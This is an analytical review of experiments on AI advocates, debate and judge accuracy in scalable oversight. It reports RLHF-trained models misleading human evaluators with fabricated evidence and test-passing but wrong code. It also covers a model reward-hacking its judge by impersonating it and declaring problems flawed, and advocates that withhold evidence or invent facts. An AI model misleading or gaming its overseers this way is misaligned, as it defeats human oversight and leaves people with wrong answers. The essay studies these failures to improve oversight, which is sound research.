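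The human judges were much better than the model judge at telling right advocates from wrong ones. They agreed with right advocates 56 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, while the model judge did so only 8 points more often. Each difference is twice the judge's accuracy minus 100%, because the advocates argued for the right answer half the time.

Even wrong advocates, therefore, did not badly mislead people. Accuracy with a right advocate cannot exceed 100%, so an average of 78% means that people picked correctly in at least 56% of the sessions in which the advocate defended the wrong answer. If they were right 95% of the time with a right advocate, they were right 61% of the time with a wrong one, about the same as with no advocate. Under the same assumption, the model judge was right 13% of the time with a wrong advocate, 35 points below its unaided score. The advocate helped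 that judge overall only because it was right often enough. By the break-even formula, an advocate that was wrong in more than about 57% of cases would have done net harm.

Khan and colleagues screened their human judges rather than sampling the public at random. They recruited 30 people through a crowdwork company that had vetted them for reasoning skills, trained them for a week on easier questions, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Even among these 21, accuracy varied widely from person to person when the advocate was wrong, so an average of 78% could include some judges who did worse than they would have alone.

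The design also made net harm unlikely for the model judge. It scored 48% alone on questions with two answers, which is no better than guessing, and an advocate that won every session would have left it at 50%. To fall below 48%, the judge would have had to agree with wrong advocates more often than with right ones. Human judges scored 60% alone, so a perfectly persuasive advocate would have lowered their accuracy by ten points. Judges in other experiments have had more accuracy to lose, and Carro and colleagues found that accuracy declined with a lone advocate while confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

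### Stronger judges and weaker advocates

To test whether a better judge would see through a persuasive advocate, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts, on the 400 questions, to judge models of different strength. The stronger models scored higher with debates, and the reference scores rose too, but scores with a lone advocate barely improved. The lone advocate therefore recovered a smaller share of the gap when the judge was stronger.

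The likely reason is that the judge lacks evidence more than reasoning ability. A clever reader who sees only the quotations one side chose still can't know what the rest of the story contains. The human judges had the same trouble, and their most common error was failing to get the key evidence from an advocate that was hiding it.

Khan and colleagues also tried weaker advocates on human judges, in their tenth experiment, which covered 32 questions and 519 judgements. They used Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. In debates scored by model judges, these had Elo ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo advocate of the main test. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it turns a difference in rating into an expected win rate:

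expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

By this formula, the GPT-4-Turbo advocate should beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of debates and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76%.

Both weaker models were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo when they argued alone. The difference between people's accuracy with right advocates and with wrong ones, h − g, was smaller. But that difference measures only the win rate, and accuracy depends on the sum of h and g. Khan and colleagues do not discuss whether people, like the model judge, were more accurate overall with the weaker lone advocates. They do report that people judged debates between the weaker models less accurately.

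The two weaker models also produced very similar results with human judges, even though model judges rated them 139 points apart, a wider gap than the one between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models are persuaded by different things. An advocate selected to convince GPT-4-Turbo may therefore persuade people less than its win rate suggests.

### How far to trust the trend

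Where Khan and colleagues found a statistically significant trend in accuracy against win rate, they added a point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate before drawing a line of best fit. The point is correct by definition, since an advocate that always wins and is right half the time must leave the judge at 50%. But no advocate in the experiment produced it, and a single point far from the others can greatly change a fitted line.

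Suppose four advocates have win rates of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the judge scores 70% with every one of them. There is no trend in these data. Adding the extra point makes the line of best fit fall by about half a percentage point of accuracy for every percentage point of win rate. The caption's wording suggests that Khan and colleagues tested for a trend first and added the point only when drawing the line. If so, the decline rests on measured data, but the slope of the line is not a reliable guide to how fast accuracy falls.

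The honesty training that accounts for the uneven gain may also exaggerate the trend. Suppose an advocate concedes in 10% of the sessions in which it has the wrong answer, and the judge is right in all of these and in 40% of the rest, so g is 46%. Best-of-N will almost always discard a concession, because the preference model gives it a very low score. If extra drafts removed every concession and changed nothing else, g would drop to 40% and overall accuracy would fall by three points, even though the advocate was no better at deceiving the judge. Once no concessions were left, this effect would cause no further decline.

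It is unclear how much of the measured decline has this cause. Khan and colleagues tried hard to prevent concessions, both through their instructions and by choosing questions whose wrong answers were easy to defend. They warn that their results may not carry over to models without a propensity for honesty. If an advocate lied fluently from the start, the judge's accuracy would be lower at first and probably fall less, because the advocate's first drafts would already be misleading. So honesty training may exaggerate the decline while making net harm look less likely than it would be with a deceptive model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that making an advocate defend an answer it would not endorse can make the lone-advocate method look weaker than it is.

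The same model, GPT-4-Turbo, chose the drafts and judged the results, so some of the arguments best-of-N found may appeal to GPT-4-Turbo in particular. Khan and colleagues say that the effects extend to judges other than the one they optimised for, but the results they present for this, with varied judges, are from debates. The curves for lone advocates use GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

The weak point in the results for people is the unaided score of 60%, which comes from a different and smaller set of questions. Khan and colleagues started that experiment three weeks after the main test and collected 480 judgements, about twenty for each of its 24 questions, so differences between people should largely average out, but differences between questions may not. The order of the answers also noticeably swayed people who guessed without a transcript. Easier questions could explain the whole 18-point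 gain only if the 47 questions in the main test were 18 points easier to guess than the other 24, which seems unlikely because both sets met the same selection criteria. A five-point difference would be much less surprising, and it would be enough to change whether people did better or worse with a wrong advocate than they did alone.

### Evidence from later work

Later papers often cite the finding, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) does in its account of earlier research, but these citations are not new tests of it. Anthony Fleming replicated part of the study with very little computing power and found that debate still helped judges when the models had not been optimised for persuasiveness, but his replication did not test the trend for lone advocates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a lone advocate that was right half the time, using human judges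 and claims about COVID-19. Judges were again more accurate with debate, but the comparison does not show what happens as a lone advocate becomes more persuasive.

An experiment in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer. It varied the number of drafts between one, two and four, with the opposing model picking the most persuasive. Out of 126 questions, the judge got 85, 90 and 89 right respectively with GPT-4o, and 85, 87 and 84 with a Claude model. Neither set of scores rises or falls steadily, and the largest difference, five questions, is about what chance could produce. The method also has two advocates, a Validator and a Falsifier, and choosing from four drafts is much weaker selection than choosing from sixteen. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the decline with a lone advocate.

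Models have also become far more persuasive than the ones in the original study. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other human persuaders. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts. The experiments did not measure judges' accuracy on questions with right and wrong answers. But if a current model won 95% of its sessions with human judges while defending the wrong answer half the time, those judges could score at most 55%, five points below what Khan and colleagues' judges scored alone.

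## Advocates trained on the judge's approval

Best-of-N sampling can only pick the most convincing of the drafts a model already writes, whereas training changes what the model writes, so a misleading argument that was once rare can become its usual approach. Training is also closer to how companies build assistants, which usually involves RLHF. Since 2024, several teams have trained a single model to win a judge's approval and measured the effect on the judge.

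### A small model trained to convince one judge

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, three New York University researchers, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The model first learned to imitate about 2,500 speeches by lone advocates, both human and GPT-4-Turbo, from the two earlier story studies. They then trained it to win over the judge, having it argue for right and wrong answers equally often, as usual.

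For each question and side, the advocate wrote two opening speeches and two follow-ups to each, which made four complete transcripts. A judge model read each transcript and gave the probability that the advocate's answer was right. A follow-up received the probability from its own transcript, and an opening speech received the average from the two transcripts that contained it. Training then made the model more likely to write the better speech in each pair. The wider the gap in scores, the stronger the preference it aimed for:

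target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(C₁ − C₂)))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the two speeches. If the judge gave the advocate 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the model should learn to prefer the first 88% of the time. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The ordinary version agreed with the lone advocate 72% of the time before the advocate had any training, and they wanted a judge whose confidence matched the advocate's actual 50% chance of being right. They also told the judge that the advocate was wrong half the time, and that unexpectedly weak arguments were a reason to reject its answer.

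Training raised the advocate's win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not change. On 433 test questions, accuracy averaged 68% across the versions of the advocate saved during training, and it was no higher with the fully trained advocate than with the one trained only to imitate speeches.

The win rate and accuracy together determine h and g. If accuracy was 68% at both ends of training, then:

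| | Before training to win | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 36% | 50% |
| Accuracy when the advocate is right (h) | 54% | 68% |
| Accuracy when the advocate is wrong (g) | 82% | 68% |

Before training, the judge was too suspicious and rejected nearly half of the advocates that were right. Training the advocates led it to accept more of the right ones, but also an equal number of additional wrong ones, so its accuracy did not change. If the advocate had been wrong only 20% of the time, the same changes in acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from about 60% to 68%.

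This flat result is compatible with the decline that Khan and colleagues found, because the two experiments cover different win rates. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest advocates more than 90% of the time, while their own advocate never got far past 50%. Because accuracy can't exceed 1.5 minus the win rate, a judge can't remain 68% accurate once the advocate wins more than 82% of cases.

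Some evidence suggests that the advocate was learning tricks specific to its judge. The trained model used 70% fewer quotations than the imitating one, though the difference was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same advocates, their win rates correlated only loosely with those from the original judge (0.51, compared with 0.98 for models trained in debate).

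Arnesen and colleagues also used the trained advocate to build two stronger baselines to compare with debate. In ensembled consultancy, one copy argues for each answer in a separate session, and the judge's two verdicts are averaged. Suppose the judge gives 70% to the right answer after hearing its advocate, and 60% to the wrong answer after hearing the other. The second verdict is a mistake, but the average still favors the right answer. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, though neither advocate sees the other's. Accuracy was 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's gain over a single advocate therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and little came from rebuttal.

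The study didn't score the judge without an advocate, so it can't directly show whether the advocate did net harm. Harm seems unlikely, since the judge had no access to the story, and the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored only 48% alone on questions from the same source. Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update on debate at Anthropic describes an earlier project that trained Claude for single-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues list their use of a baseline as one difference from his work, which suggests that his has no lone-advocate figure to compare.

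### People judging a model trained on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the more ordinary case, in which nobody tells the model to defend a wrong answer. The model answers a question and argues for its answer, and training rewards it for answers people are likely to approve.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and explained its choice. They trained it separately on two reward models, which predict human ratings. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, taken from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each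 problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged work the models had produced before and after this training, without knowing which version they were seeing. For the story questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in that time. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Each version of each model was tested on 250 questions.

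Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's verdicts considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate of evaluators | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
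| Programs, reward from simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and people's accuracy fell by 14.4. Since the model was right about as often as before, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For stories with the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8 of the 9 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. With the other story reward, accuracy fell by more than twice as much as approval rose, so people must also have approved correct answers less often.

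Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors with the trained models. Carelessness alone does not explain this. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories with both versions, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of predicted approval. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people much less, so the problem lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

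The trained story model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Unlike in the lone-advocate experiments, the software didn't mark false quotations, so people had to search the story themselves. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read. One passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

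So the fall in accuracy persists with training when real people are the judges and the advocate chooses its own answer. It is harder to say whether people ended up worse off than with no advocate, because Wen and colleagues did not test people answering without the model's output. Such a test would hardly have been possible for programs, since the program was what people were judging.

For the stories, chance is a rough substitute for a baseline without help. The questions had two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% means that people were right 41.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This looks like net harm, but some of the errors may be hesitation over correct answers, because people could say they were unsure and Wen and colleagues counted this as disagreeing with the model. People skimming the story for three minutes with no argument to read might also score below 50%,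 because the wrong option was the one that earlier readers had found most tempting.

### A lone model rewarded by a weaker judge

AI models increasingly replace people as raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdict is the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, used a single model trained this way as the baseline for debate. Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges.

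The lone advocate, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition mathematics problems and showed its solutions to a judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the advocate's reward was the share of favourable votes. The advocate chose its own answers. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

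The model's accuracy on problems held out from training rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising, which researchers call reward hacking. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated to it.

The trained model wrote comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, it was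 fooled sooner.

In another run, the lone model had instructions to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training on the judge's approval raised it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending a mistake. The model started to exploit the judge only later. The same reward can therefore lower the share of dishonest answers early in training and raise it later.

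This experiment does measure the judge's own ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. At its peak, the lone model was right six points more often, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done better than one working alone. That advantage would disappear if the model's accuracy fell to 66.7%. A falling correlation does not show that this happened, because a judge that accepts every answer cannot tell right from wrong but is still right as often as the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that where nobody knows the right answers, developers also cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

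Training with a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong, raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up through many more training steps. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose similar experiment also had a single-model baseline. In that experiment, the accuracy of the solutions rose, but the critic in the debates exploited the judge by learning to make spurious criticisms. That exploitation is therefore not evidence about a lone advocate. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began.

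Zhou (2026) reports a more extreme result in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small model, Qwen3 4B, judged its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems and trained on those verdicts. Zhou made the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's approval did not become inflated in a control run that rewarded correct answers, so rewarding approval caused the inflation. Zhou's reported error rates imply that the judge's verdicts were right about 48% of the time before training and 27% after, while rejecting every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

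The same model could solve about 93% of the problems whose proposed answers were wrong, yet it accepted 72% of those wrong answers, even when instructed to recompute the solution before deciding. When Zhou made it commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a proposed answer first kept the model from using what it could work out alone, which is a net harm on those problems.

Training also made wrong answers more convincing to judges that were not used in it. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. Changing the judge is therefore not a reliable safeguard, although Arnesen and colleagues had found that their lone advocate's gains carried over only weakly to another judge.

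The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong, because approval can exceed accuracy only when the judge approves wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right on about 84% of problems, and approval exceeded accuracy by 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model started at 89% accuracy, approval did not exceed accuracy. The 20% accuracy in the main experiment is artificial, and the models are small, so the results show more about how far a judge's approval can exceed accuracy than about how far it usually does.

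### Persuasion on questions without a right answer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a conversation moves people's opinions. It is the revised version of the study that compared AI systems with canvassers and champion debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

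Elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at major international competitions, moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

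The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

None of this shows that such a system would make people less accurate on factual questions. Policy positions and donations can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether persuasion moved people towards the truth or away from it.

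## Tasks the judge could have answered alone

The same advocate, arguing equally well, can help a judge on one set of questions and do net harm on another, depending on how many the judge could answer alone. A judge who can only guess, as in the story experiments, has little accuracy to lose and may pick up useful facts from the advocate. If the judge already knows most of the answers, a correct advocate adds little, and a wrong one can persuade the judge to abandon correct answers.

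### Room to gain and room to lose

Suppose the experimenter makes the advocate defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge starts from the answer it would have given alone. Suppose also that hearing a case for an answer it already favours never puts the judge off. Two rates then decide the outcome. Call t the rate at which a right advocate corrects a judge who had the wrong answer, and f the rate at which a wrong advocate misleads a judge who had the right one. If b is the judge's unaided accuracy, then

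change in accuracy = ½ × [(1 − b)t − bf]

If a judge working alone answers a share b of questions correctly, an advocate for the right answer can help only on the 1 − b it would get wrong, and an advocate for the wrong answer can do harm only on the b it would get right. These shares are equal at b = 50%, but at b = 90% the judge has nine right answers to lose for every mistake it could correct.

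The table is based on an advocate that corrects 60% of the judge's mistakes when the advocate is right and changes 30% of the judge's right answers to wrong ones when it is wrong, so the judge is twice as easy to move towards the truth as away from it.

| Judge's unaided accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 100 sessions | Right answers lost per 100 sessions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | +7.5 points |
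| 60% | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 11.25 | −3.75 |
| 90% | 3 | 13.5 | −10.5 |

This advocate does net harm when the judge would score more than two thirds alone. More generally, the advocate does net harm when t is less than b / (1 − b) times f. To avoid net harm, right advocates must change the judge's mind at least 1.5 times as often as wrong ones if the judge would score 60% alone, and at least nine times as often if it would score 90%.

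For many people on many questions, f probably falls as b rises, because someone who knows an answer is harder to sway than someone who guessed it. If f falls fast enough, a knowledgeable judge loses nothing. But that drop isn't guaranteed. Zhou's small model accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown, even to problems it could solve by itself.

Hiding a text from the judge lowers b, so the judge has less to lose, and raises t, because the advocate can now supply facts the judge lacks. It probably also raises f, since the judge can't see what the advocate leaves out.

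### People who had not read the story

Michael and colleagues ran 96 sessions with a human advocate and 76 with GPT-4, all with human judges. The judges picked the right answer 74% of the time with the human advocates and 80% with GPT-4. Splitting the sessions by whether the advocate was right gives a stranger picture:

| | Human advocate | GPT-4 advocate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 74% | 80% |
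| Advocate right (h) | about 88% | 74% |
| Advocate wrong (g) | 60% | 87% |

The 88% is inferred from the other two figures in its column, assuming the advocates were right in half the sessions. People arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. With GPT-4, judges did better when the advocate was wrong than when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie, or gets the model to make a good case for the other side, has a strong sign that the model is defending the wrong answer. A judge who finds no lie still can't be sure there isn't one, so the judge keeps some doubt about an honest advocate until the end.

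The quantity of evidence doesn't explain the difference, because the judges who worked with GPT-4 saw less of the story and did at least as well. Human advocates supplied about 402 characters of new quotation per round, out of the 500 allowed, and GPT-4 supplied 169. A quarter of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted.

Michael and colleagues interpret the drop from 80% to 74% as a sign that judges do worse as lone advocates become more skilled. The evidence is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance with so few sessions. The human sessions started in June 2023 and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the group of participants changed over time. Michael and colleagues add that GPT-4's honesty training may explain part of the gap.

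The study is weaker evidence about net harm than its accuracy figures suggest, because it has no score for unaided judges and uses chance as a stand-in. Accuracy was about 24 points above the 50% expected by chance with human advocates and about 30 points above it with GPT-4.

Judges scored above 50% even when the advocate was wrong, so by the break-even formula no dishonest share would have made these advocates harmful, as long as the judges kept reacting to them the same way. But I would not rely heavily on the 60%, which comes from roughly 48 sessions and could easily be a few points too high. These judges were also unusually well prepared. Most of the 19 participants were competitive debaters. They took turns as advocates and judges and learned the right answer after every session, so they knew from experience how someone defends a wrong answer.

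### Right more often, but too sure

There is one measure on which the same judges would have done better with no advocate at all. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is here the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who flips a coin at the start, or simply says 50%, scores −1. Judges averaged −1.24 with human advocates and −1.16 with GPT-4. With human debates they averaged −0.89.

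Michael and colleagues attribute this to the deduction for extra rounds. With about four rounds a session, the deduction is at most about 0.2, and adding it back leaves both scores close to −1. So even without the deduction, the judges scored barely better than a coin flip on this measure, although they were right about three times in four.

That can happen because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always says 74% averages −0.83. A judge who is right equally often but always says 95% averages −1.18, because each mistake loses 4.3 points. The judges' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average with a lone advocate, compared with 11 in human debates. With human advocates, they were too confident at every level.

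This is not net harm, but it would still matter to anyone who acts on the judge's confidence, for example by sending only the doubtful cases for a second opinion.

### Evidence the advocate keeps back

Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong human verdict. They found that with a lone advocate, the most common cause of error was hidden evidence. With debate, it was weak argument from the side that was right, usually a poor choice of quotations.

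Michael and colleagues did the same for their own sessions and counted the causes, allowing more than one per session. Their percentages fit a total of 25 wrong verdicts with human advocates:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest advocate | 52% |
| Advocate played to a false intuition of the judge's | 24% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 20% |
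| Honest advocate failed to present important evidence | 20% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% |

Rhetoric accounts for two of the 25 and missing evidence for 13, so warning judges about rhetoric would have helped very little. Some judges drew out the decisive passage through careful questioning, but they had to suspect that it existed and ask the right question. Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when there is more evidence or the advocate is better at concealing it.

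Withheld evidence can easily explain why judges do worse as advocates improve, because a better advocate conceals more. But it doesn't by itself make a judge less accurate than one with no advocate, who hasn't seen the missing passages either. For that to happen, the passages shown by an advocate for the wrong answer must mislead the judge more than those shown by an advocate for the right answer help. This is hard for an advocate to achieve when the judge knows nothing about the story.

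### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the comparison on tasks where the judge does know something. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to a right answer and one wrong answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the advocate. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, which was far weaker, through GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The study otherwise largely followed Khan and colleagues' procedure, with three rounds and one session for each side of a question.

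The tasks fall into three groups:

| Group | Tasks | What the advocate has that the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA with an expert's explanation attached | The text, plus any difference between the models |
| No hidden text | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects; GSM8K, school mathematics written as short programs; PrOntoQA, logic puzzles; TruthfulQA; GPQA, very hard science questions | Only the difference between the models |
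| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures that both sides can see | Nothing, because only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images and it took both roles |

Every arrangement used the same questions, which allowed a paired test. The test swaps two arrangements' results at random on each question, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Kenton and colleagues called a difference significant if this happened less than 5% of the time.

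On the hidden-text tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with either a lone advocate or no help. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it read the article itself, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge does best when it uses the information directly. The three judges' higher accuracy with debate doesn't show whether a lone advocate was better or worse than no help. The clearest figures for this kind of task are still those of Khan and colleagues, in which a lone advocate helped a model judge a little and people a good deal.

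On the tasks with no hidden text, judges again did better with debate than with the lone advocate. The comparison between debate and the judge alone differed from judge to judge, and putting the two results together shows where the lone advocate must have landed:

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone | Lone advocate compared with judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) | Not settled by this ordering |
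| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not settled by this ordering |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse | Worse |

The last column is deduced from two comparisons. If a judge scores lower with debate than alone, and lower still with a single advocate, then it scores lower with a single advocate than with no help. This happened to both the strongest and the weakest judge, apparently for opposite reasons.

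In the study's results on chosen advocacy, Gemini Pro 1.5 gave the right answer to 84% of the questions with no hidden text and to 71% of those with images. Its accuracy as a judge working alone should be about the same, since it was the same model facing the same questions. At 84%, right advocates would have to change its mind more than five times as often as wrong ones for a lone advocate not to lower its accuracy.

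Gemma 7B had less accuracy to lose, but Kenton and colleagues think it is too weak to learn much from the arguments. A judge like that moves towards whatever answer the advocate argues for. If right and wrong advocates shift it equally often, t and f are equal, and the advocate does net harm to any judge who would score above 50% alone. Low ability reduces this harm only by bringing the judge's solo score closer to 50%.

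Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judges most informative about real oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, but not far weaker. A lone advocate could either help or hurt these two judges, at least on this ordering.

On images, the judge was significantly less accurate with the lone advocate than with any other arrangement, including no advocate. The paper's appendix lists images as an exception to the clear difference between debate and the lone advocate, which casts some doubt on that comparison but not on the one with the judge alone. The result rests on only 128 questions and one judge, though a difference has to be fairly large to reach significance on so few questions. The advocate had the same picture and the same abilities as the judge, so it knew nothing the judge didn't, and it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

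Kenton and colleagues reasonably set this judge aside when they discuss oversight, because they aren't trying to solve the problem of a model supervising its equal. But it is the study's most revealing case for the question of net harm, because the advocate knows nothing useful that the judge doesn't and can only influence it through persuasion.

The advocate left the judge worse off even though it was not especially persuasive. Kenton and colleagues describe picking the best of four drafts only for the debaters, and they acknowledge that honesty training may have hampered the advocate when it defended wrong answers. Cutting the sessions from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so asking questions wasn't protecting the judge much. Letting the judge reason step by step before answering did not help consistently, and sometimes made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect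 that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the advocate.

In all of these results, the advocate argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues call the lone advocate a weak baseline for that reason, and an advocate that chose its own side would be wrong much less often.

### Missing facts and missing skill

Khan and colleagues note that their advocates and judges differed only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better than the people who check them. An advocate who knows more than the judge can help and mislead in different ways from one who reasons better.

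An advocate can supply facts the judge is missing, and a genuine quotation is useful even from someone who can't be trusted. Kenton and colleagues point to evidence in Khan and colleagues' experiments that most of the benefit came from verified quotations, and that judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. They were discussing debate, so this may not hold for a lone advocate, who picks every quotation. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from reading pieces of the story, and that the arguments may have hindered the judges.

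If the judge has all the facts but can't work out the answer, the advocate has to offer reasoning rather than quotations, and the value of that reasoning depends on whether the judge can check what it couldn't have produced. Sometimes checking is easy. Few people could say whether 8,633 is prime, but an advocate for "no" can point out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which anyone can confirm with a pencil. A lying advocate for "yes" has nothing comparable to offer. But if the number were prime, the honest advocate would have no short demonstration either, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe.

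Of the tasks with no hidden text, the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA should be among the easiest to check. Each answer is a chain of simple steps, and the wrong chain is made by negating statements in the right one. Kenton and colleagues looked at twelve debates on these puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing side had correctly identified the flaw. A judge who errs even after the flaw is pointed out is unlikely to find it when a lone advocate has every reason not to mention it. In the story sessions, judges mostly went wrong because they never saw the decisive evidence, whereas here they had it.

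However, tasks without a hidden text don't completely isolate skill. An advocate may have learned things in training that the judge did not, and the judge has no document in which to look them up. Khan and colleagues warn that stronger models may have such knowledge that tools can't easily verify.

A sample session published by Kenton and colleagues shows what that looks like. The question, from TruthfulQA, is when an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go, and the advocate has to defend 1996 against the correct option, 2016. It claims that a program won such a game in 1996. The judge asks which program, and against whom. The advocate replies that the details may be in less accessible archives and offers Handtalk, a program from the 1990s. The judge points out that the claim has changed and asks again for the player's name and a source. The advocate says that records from that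 time are hard to find, and the judge picks 2016.

The questioning is good, but it may have achieved nothing. Both sides in this session were Gemini Pro 1.5, so the judge may have known about 2016 from the start. If it did, three rounds of argument could only return it to its original answer or lead it to a wrong one. The judge also couldn't check anything the advocate said, whereas in the story experiments a false quotation would at least have been labelled.

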